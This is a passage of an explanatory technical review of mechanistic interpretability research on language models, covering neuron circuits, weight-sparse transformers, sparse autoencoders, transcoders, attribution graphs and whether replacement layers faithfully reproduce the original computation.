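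The neurons in a larger circuit for sentence openings like "The secretaries near the cars" have plausible roles. At the subject and the word after it, many are middle-layer neurons that respond to grammatical number. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", just before the verb, late-layer neurons are more common, including one that fires before forms of "be". Attention must have carried the grammatical number of "secretaries" to that position.

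To find these roles, Arora and colleagues had to read the texts that activated the neurons most strongly themselves. The automatic description of the plural neuron, for example, mentions "words indicating qualities or categories", which does not suggest grammatical number.

A circuit with few neurons can also have many connections. The researchers started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weaker edges between them, but still needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

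### From Dallas to Austin

A question like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model could instead have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features to find evidence of both steps in one model. Arora and colleagues later looked for the steps in the neurons of another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

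For the Dallas question, they kept the 257 neurons whose attribution scores were at least 0.5% of the sum of the model's five highest token scores. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

The labels are sometimes loose. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues find it striking that the groups match the categories of the Anthropic study, but they knew those categories when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, so some of the match may come from the selection.

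Steering gives better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of all neurons in a group by a constant between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Every group except "state" could change the top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is hard to explain if the model only links Dallas directly to Austin. However, the researchers chose a separate constant for each group and reported these results for a single question.

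They then tested one of the model's 459,000 neurons on all 50 questions. It is in layer 23, belongs to the "say a capital" group, and has the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Scaling its activation to between 0 and 2 times the normal value had a surprisingly large effect for a single neuron: it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model therefore has the state available as a possible answer, and this neuron helps it get from the state to the capital.

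### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

In both cases the researchers decided in advance what to look for. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together and only then asked what the groups do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

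|h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. This is the linear estimate of how much log p would change if h went to zero.

The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and connected two neurons if they appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard graph-clustering algorithm then divided the resulting graph into groups, which the paper calls communities. They repeated the clustering at six levels of coarseness and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of prompts.

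One of the groups makes the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, on 8,000 prompts that end in "an". Setting the six to zero gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. When they instead kept these six and four always-on neurons, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. If the model had been certain of the next token, a divergence of 4.99 would mean that the token's probability fell to 0.7%, and 0.053 would mean that it fell to 95%.

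Zeroing everything in the six layers except the six always-on neurons gave a median of 3.15, which is less damage than removing those six neurons alone. Some of the other neurons probably push the prediction in a different direction, but the six normally outweigh them.

To see what each of the six neurons contributes, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts where the full group had passed the earlier tests. They kept the other neurons in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones.

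| Neurons kept, out of the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and it is a real example of the min(a + b, 1) problem. The pair in layers 5 and 14 is nearly sufficient, but the other four neurons can produce most of the effect without it, so anyone who stopped at the pair would miss part of the mechanism. Ablating the neurons one at a time would be more misleading, since none of them would seem to matter.

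Other groups have no such redundancy. One group of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the filename "Delta.exe" in a passage about malware. Removing one of these seven neurons raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much text do the groups explain?

Shilov and colleagues count a prompt as explained if a single group of neurons passes three tests in the same set of layers. First, removing the group must change the prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Second, removing every neuron in those layers except the always-on ones must also change it substantially, because otherwise adding the group back would have little change to undo. Third, keeping only the group and the always-on neurons must leave the prediction nearly unchanged (a KL divergence of at most 0.2).

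On new prompts, 10.3% passed for at least one layer, 8.7% for at least four and 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer were enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Even for these prompts, the explanation covers only the MLP neurons in the tested layers, while attention and all the other layers run normally. Some of the coverage is due to chance, because with thousands of groups and many sets of layers to try, some combination will occasionally pass. Groups made by shuffling neurons between the real groups within each layer still explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups in the same smaller experiment.

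The results don't show why about 90% of prompts remain unexplained. The model may use many neurons for those predictions. But the method analyses only the last token, assigns each neuron to one group at each level of coarseness, and can miss behaviours that are rare in its data. A prompt also remains unexplained if removing the MLP neurons in the tested layers barely affects the model's prediction.

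The explained behaviours are mostly simple. A language model sorted a large subset of the groups by function, and common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31% of the prompts these groups explained. Only 3% of the groups deal with grammar, but they accounted for another 15% of the prompts because rules like the one for "an" apply so often. Fact retrieval, copying from the context and calculation accounted for 3% in total.

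### Linear estimates choose the neurons

The search for circuits depends heavily on linear approximations. Arora and colleagues selected neurons with RelP, and Shilov and colleagues used ordinary gradients. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their activation alone, the groups explained only 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Ranking by gradient alone gave 6.3%, and ranking by the product of activation and gradient gave 9.9%. A strongly active neuron may have no effect on the prediction, and its activation alone doesn't show whether it does.

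Both teams then tested the selected neurons by intervening in the original, non-linear model, so an inaccurate estimate can make them miss a small circuit or include unnecessary neurons, but it cannot make a bad circuit pass the tests. The sizes of the reported circuits are upper bounds on how many neurons a behaviour needs under these tests, and a better selection method might yield smaller circuits.

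### Few neurons for one behaviour, many for one token

Tigges and colleagues removed 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This ablation experiment measures how many neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text in general, not the size of a circuit. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen for a token. They left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

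The same post reports how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

This result is compatible with the finding that 200 neurons are enough for subject-verb agreement. In that test, the circuit only had to distinguish two forms of one verb, and the other neurons were set to their average activations. Here the neurons that are kept have to preserve the whole prediction while all the others are set to zero. The experiment also selects neurons by how strongly they activate, which is a poor guide to their importance, so selecting them by attribution might require far fewer.

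Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one dominant role, which is more encouraging for circuit analysis. If this holds in other models, a researcher who works out what a neuron does in one circuit can often reuse the answer in the next.

For factual knowledge, however, circuits may have to be large. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. Apparently, we can interpret how a model recalls a fact without being able to identify a few neurons that store it.

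### Training a model to have small circuits

If circuits are large because neurons have so many connections, one solution is to train models with fewer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

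One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer write two signals to the residual stream. The first signal marks an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

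In another circuit, the model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that this signal would become too weak in a long nested list, so the model would close it with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than an ablation score on the task used to find the circuit. However, the counting in this circuit happens in attention, not in an MLP layer.

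Individual weights in such models can be interpretable too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled non-zero MLP weights from one of Gao's models. For about 15% of them, they found a short description that reliably predicts when the weight matters, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best models. As a possible way around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more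 likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

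## How does a sparse replacement layer make the computation readable?

Gao and colleagues had to train new models to get small circuits. It takes less compute to keep an existing model and train a sparse substitute for each of its MLP layers. The substitute has many more units than the original layer, but only a few are active on any one token. The method developed from sparse autoencoders, which have the same architecture but are trained for a different task.

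### What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector a from inside a model and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds the activations of the features, often tens of thousands of them, and â is an attempt to rebuild a. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activations so that most entries of z are zero. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second penalty and keep only the k largest activations (TopK), while others zero every activation below a learned threshold (JumpReLU). All of these methods describe a as a sum of a few directions, ideally with one meaning each.

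A researcher who trains one autoencoder on an MLP layer's input and another on its output can see which features are present before and after the layer, but not how the layer computes one set from the other. Thousands of neurons lie in between, and the effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on which of them are on. For example, in the |x| network, a feature that increases x raises the output at x = 3 and lowers it at x = −2.

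*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the limits of patching. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames makes some output feature fire in one text, but not whether English surnames also make that output feature fire, or whether the Polish feature has the same effect in other texts.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same architecture, but it reads the MLP layer's input x and has to produce the layer's output:

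z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Its training loss is

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ Σ zᵢ(x)

Others had proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore them in detail. A transcoder is an MLP layer that is wider and sparser than the one it replaces. Feature i has an encoder direction eᵢ, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction dᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

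A transcoder has a harder task than an autoencoder because it must compute the vector that an autoencoder receives as input, but transcoders still do well. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two in a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set. An autoencoder could in principle have found exactly that set, but the transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration.

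Transcoders and autoencoders are closer in ordinary language models. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each type from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. When they inserted each type into models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did no more damage than equally sparse autoencoders. However, they had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders, which may have given transcoders an advantage.

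### One connection, two factors

The main advantage of a transcoder is that connections between features become easy to calculate. When feature i fires, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A feature j in a later layer takes the weighted sum eⱼ · x + bⱼ, where x is the sum of everything earlier layers have added. The part of that weighted sum that comes from feature i is therefore

eⱼ · (zᵢdᵢ) = zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

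Only zᵢ depends on the input. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed, so we can compute it from the weights without running the model.

Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates. Two early features have decoder directions A = (2, 1) and B = (−1, 1), and a later feature C has encoder direction (1, 0.5) and constant −1. The fixed connections are 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 from A to C and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 from B to C.

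| Activation of A | Activation of B | From A | From B | Constant | Sum | Activation of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |

A always pushes C up and B always pushes it down, and the activations determine how hard they push on a given input.

In an ungated MLP, the product of one neuron's output direction and a later neuron's input direction is also fixed, as it is for transcoder units. The transcoder's advantage is that few of its units are active at once, and they may be easier to interpret than neurons. Each unit also has a single input direction, even when the original neurons are gated and have two.

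The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder direction by each token's starting vector shows which tokens in the vocabulary would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues used these tools to work out what a feature in GPT-2 Small responds to before looking at any text. They traced its connections back to features for semicolons at the current token and for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, such as the one in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They then looked at the texts that activated it most and found that the guess was right.

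Fixed connections can also mislead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found large connections between features that never fire together, so these connections have no effect in practice. They had to filter the connections by how often both features are active before most connections made sense.

### Greater-than in GPT-2

Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small predicts a two-digit number above 37. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to a few components, including the MLP in layer 10, and studied that MLP's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues repeated the analysis with a transcoder in place of the MLP.

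They ran the model on all 100 prompts of this form, from 1700 to 1799, and looked for the features in layer 10 whose activations varied most. The top three each fire on starting years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. Several such features together give a rough version of "greater than", although none compares two numbers. Attention head 1 in layer 9 carries information about the starting year to these features.

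The researchers then kept only the k features with the highest variance, set the rest to zero, and measured how much more probability the model gave to later years than to earlier ones. They did the same with the original layer's neurons. A few features recovered most of the original performance, and with fewer than 24 features, the transcoder did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because that feature promoted all years about equally.

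That drop shows that variance is a poor way to choose units. Shilov and colleagues later found that ranking neurons by activation alone also works badly, so fewer neurons might have been enough with a better ranking. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer.

### Adding a linear path

The Jacobian of a ReLU transcoder is the sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active features. With 32 features on, its rank is at most 32, whereas the Jacobian of the original layer can have a rank in the hundreds. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a matrix that acts on every input:

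TC(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

A skip transcoder combines sparse features with a linear approximation of the MLP layer. When no features are active, only the linear approximation remains. The features only need to supply the part of the layer's output that a single matrix cannot.

To test the features, Paulo and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then had the same model use the description to judge whether the feature fires in a given excerpt. Half of the excerpts activated the feature, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers also measured how much the whole model's loss rose with the substitute in place. All the substitutes below use 32 active features.

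| Model | Correct judgements, autoencoder | Correct judgements, skip transcoder | Loss increase, autoencoder | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The better descriptions do not depend on the added matrix, since a plain transcoder for Pythia-160M already scored 78.7%. The lower loss does. The plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the autoencoder. Part of the layer's work has thus moved into a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues left for others to interpret. (Another variant replaces the features with a sparse mixture of linear transforms.)

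### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat or strengthen the same signal in successive layers. Separate transcoders for each layer turn this into a chain of near-identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

They used a cross-layer transcoder to shorten such paths. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer ℓ is

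ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) z_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where z_k holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. All the Copenhagen features then collapse into layer 1. The original model may really need the intermediate steps, however, and a shortcut of this kind hides them.

A feature now needs a decoder direction for every layer it writes to, so training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, needed 17 hours on eight such processors for Llama 3.2 1B.

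The compute required also shows in what developers have released. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) published transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used single-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen 3 models.

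### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the features that are active on one prompt lead to one prediction. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". They build the graph in five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the numbers by which its normalisation layers divide. These stay frozen from here on.
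2. Replace every MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error vector, the difference between the true output and the reconstruction. The substitute model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Create a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error vector, and the most likely output tokens.
4. Draw an edge from each node to every later node it affects directly. The edge's weight is the source's activation times a connection weight, which adds up all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.
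5. Prune the graph by removing nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

In the table for feature C, the edge from A has weight 5 and the edge from B has weight −0.5 at the first input. If an earlier error vector is (0.4, −0.2), it adds an edge with weight 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and C's weighted sum rises from 3.5 to 3.8. An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can't trace it any further.

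Pruning has to count indirect influence as well. The researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of any length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a token supplies 60% of a feature's input, and that feature supplies 50% of the output's input, the token's influence along that path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

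The researchers then group similar features by hand. In the acronym graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these lead to features for "say DAG". To test this in the original model, they reversed the sign of one group's activations at a time. Reversing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the features for "say DA", as expected from the graph.

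### The graph is a local linear description

With the attention weights and divisors frozen, every edge is linear, and the only non-linear step left is the threshold that determines whether each feature is on. An attribution graph is therefore similar to Golden's frozen-gate matrices. Like them, it reproduces the output exactly at one input, with no guarantee for other inputs. Golden's method multiplies all the steps into one matrix per token, whereas the graph keeps them separate, with a node for each intermediate feature.

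The graph also shows why a feature is on, which a frozen-gate matrix cannot. The feature's incoming edges add up to the weighted sum that took it past its threshold. But the graph has no nodes for features that are off, and sometimes those matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about a known person. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know which missing features to look for. Comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown person can reveal them.

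Because attention is frozen, the graph also does not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question, it shows that the model answered B because of features at option B, but not how the model determined that B was correct.

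### How good are the replacements?

The hardest test replaces all the MLP layers at once and omits the error vectors. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

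Image models show a similar loss of detail. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

Two scores measure how much an attribution graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct input that does not come from errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. If a path has three steps and errors supply 20% of the input at each, completeness is 0.8 and the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

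Shorter paths raise the replacement score even if the individual steps are no more accurate. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for single-layer transcoders, although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78).

For the open models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8, completeness of 0.95, and 70–80% of the variance explained. Whipp's linear surrogates explained an average of 57% of the variance across GPT-2's 12 layers. The two variance figures come from different texts and may average over layers differently, but they suggest that much of what a transcoder reproduces is linear.

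A better reconstruction doesn't always make a better graph. A joint replication by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, found that skip transcoders for GPT-2 reconstruct the layers more accurately than plain ones but don't get better replacement scores. The skip transcoders' linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers, which don't raise the score. Similarly, fine-tuning a set of transcoders to match the original model's predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

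On some prompts, errors hide the explanation completely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. They could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. This seriously limits the method's use in safety work, where unusual inputs matter most.

It is also unclear how much more readable the features are than neurons. In the 18-layer model, transcoders clearly did better than neurons whose weak activations were set to zero. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used sparse features to capture how the reasoning model QwQ-32B differs from its base model. On strong activations, however, descriptions of these features scored only slightly higher than descriptions of the model's own neurons (0.80 versus 0.78). Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude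 that many transcoder features are effectively just neurons.

### Rewriting a layer in words

If the descriptions of a transcoder's features were good enough, they could replace its encoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this with one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained a skip transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, and had a language model describe each feature in a sentence. Llama 3 8B then read a text and one description at a time, and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should fire on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match each feature's usual activation range, then passed the 32 highest to the decoder.

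With all the features simulated, the rewritten layer gave the model a loss similar to setting the MLP output to zero, and equal to that of a Pythia model 10–15% of the way through training. Using the transcoder with its real encoder had already raised the loss to that of a model about 25% of the way through training. With more accurate rescaling, the rewritten layer did better than zeroing the MLP output, so part of the problem was calibration.

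The main problem was false positives. Llama correctly classified only about 80% of the cases where a feature is off, which means it switched on roughly 6,500 features per token by mistake. Even 99% accuracy on these cases would produce about 320 mistakes per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The usual tests of descriptions hide this problem because half of their examples activate the feature, while in real text fewer than one in a thousand does on average.

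Tigges and colleagues got much better results from descriptions of neurons. But they simulated strong activations of individual neurons, and a description can pass that test without being precise enough to help rebuild a whole layer.

### Splitting and absorption

Even an accurate transcoder may divide the computation into inconvenient pieces. One common problem is feature splitting, where several narrow features replace a general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew.

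In feature absorption, a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because a "lion" feature already encodes the first letter. The general feature then has exceptions that its description probably omits.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the layer's output at "lion" is g + s, where g stands for "starts with L", s stands for everything else about lions, and the two are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Two features, one for each vector, would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along g + s would give the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. TopK has the same bias, since the single feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

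Absorption also occurs in transcoders. Paulo and colleagues found it about as common there as in sparse autoencoders, though their measurements were noisy. Barez and colleagues list further defects of sparse autoencoders, including features that never fire, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed used in training. The Google DeepMind team that produced the largest open release of such tools says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on them a lower priority.

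A smaller transcoder has more general features but captures less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead used large transcoders and grouped related features by hand. Grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism, because different members of a group fire on different prompts.

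## Do replacement layers compute in the same way as the originals?

Splitting and absorption make a transcoder harder to read, but it can still represent the layer's computation accurately. A worse problem arises if the transcoder produces the right outputs using a different mechanism from the original layer, because an attribution graph would then contain steps the model never takes. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) calls a substitute mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the layer it replaces. Matching outputs can't establish this. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can return the same list through different steps.

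A transcoder describes a layer's computation, but it may compute the output in a different way, so it can match the layer on ordinary text and still differ on unusual inputs. This difference is limited because each transcoder replaces a single layer and has to match the model's state after that layer. Sparse autoencoders have less of this problem because they only describe which activations a model contains.

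### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah applied the |x| network to every number in a long list, so that each output is ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), and trained transcoders to imitate it. When most coordinates were zero and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly these ReLU units. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that fires on p and outputs p:

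p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The original network has no counterpart to this feature and processes p like any other input. But the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so memorising p reduces the penalty. The effect grew with the strength of the penalty and with how often p appeared.

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and no other feature fires near p. At p, the product p · x is 3, the activation is 1, and the output is (1, 1, 1) in the first three coordinates, which is correct. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the true output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The transcoder therefore matches the original layer at p but responds differently when the input changes.

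The Jacobians at p capture this difference. For the first three coordinates, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has a one in all nine places. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between two such matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

alignment = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. In the example, the alignment is 3 / (√3 × 3), or 0.58. Researchers usually average the alignment over many inputs. A score of 1 means the Jacobians are proportional, so a substitute that responds twice as strongly as the original to every change would still score 1.

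Olah also tried to fix the problem by adding a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two Jacobians. Calculating whole Jacobians for a real layer would take too much compute, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the right penalty on average. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three coordinates of p remained slightly wrong.

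A transcoder could match the original layer's Jacobian more closely without matching its mechanism any better, by learning features with large weights that are barely active and so add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable if the model uses superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also have other functions, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the other functions. A readable substitute should leave out the small ones. All of this is informal work on a toy model, and Olah asks readers to treat it as such.

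### Accurate outputs from the wrong units

In language models too, a replacement layer can match the original's outputs closely without fully recovering its mechanism. In *Sparse Transformer*, the small model whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors, a transcoder had as many features as the layer has neurons (8,192) and the same number active (eight). Its normalised squared error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between the layer's true output directions and their closest matches in the transcoder was 0.71. Random directions would score roughly 0.24 in a model of this size, so the transcoder had found much of the structure, but less than an error of 1% would suggest. A sparse autoencoder scored 0.47 on the same measure.

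Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary gated MLP to reproduce the output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The MLP had the same architecture and number of neurons (10,240) as the original, so an exact copy was possible. It left 2.3% of the output's variance unexplained but matched only 73% of the original's neurons. An MLP with a quarter of the neurons matched 6%. Low error therefore doesn't guarantee that the neurons match, even when an exact copy is possible.

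### Switching on whole linear maps

Sparsity limits a transcoder's Jacobian too, because each active feature adds only one to its rank. For example, Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, but one of Google's transcoders for it has about 47 active features per token in the layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled. On a typical input, small changes in more than 2,500 independent directions therefore don't affect the transcoder's output at all. The original layer has thousands of neurons and isn't restricted in this way.

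In 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed switching on entire matrices instead of single directions. Their substitute for an MLP layer, called a MOLT, computes

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The sum runs over all transforms t. The direction eₜ and threshold bₜ determine when transform t is active, and the product UₜVₜ is the linear map it then applies to the residual stream. A sparsity penalty keeps most transforms off. If φ were an on/off switch, two transforms could reproduce |x|, one multiplying positive inputs by 1 and the other negative inputs by −1. The method is thus intermediate between using one linear map for all inputs and using a separate Jacobian for each.

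Full-rank matrices would need too many parameters, so the transforms have ranks of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512. Each time the rank halves, the number of transforms doubles, so every rank gets the same share of the parameters. This mix worked best of those tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the researchers did not explore the options fully.

On the middle layer of that model, MOLTs had a much lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders with 32 times as many parameters that trained for 32 times as many steps, using 1,024 times as much compute. The transcoders' error had almost stopped falling at that scale, possibly because of poor tuning.

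However, counting active units favours MOLTs, because an active transform contributes a matrix of rank 32 or more, while an active transcoder feature contributes only one direction. The matrix gives a person much more to understand. The result is therefore good evidence that MOLTs predict the layer's output efficiently, but weaker evidence that they simplify the layer.

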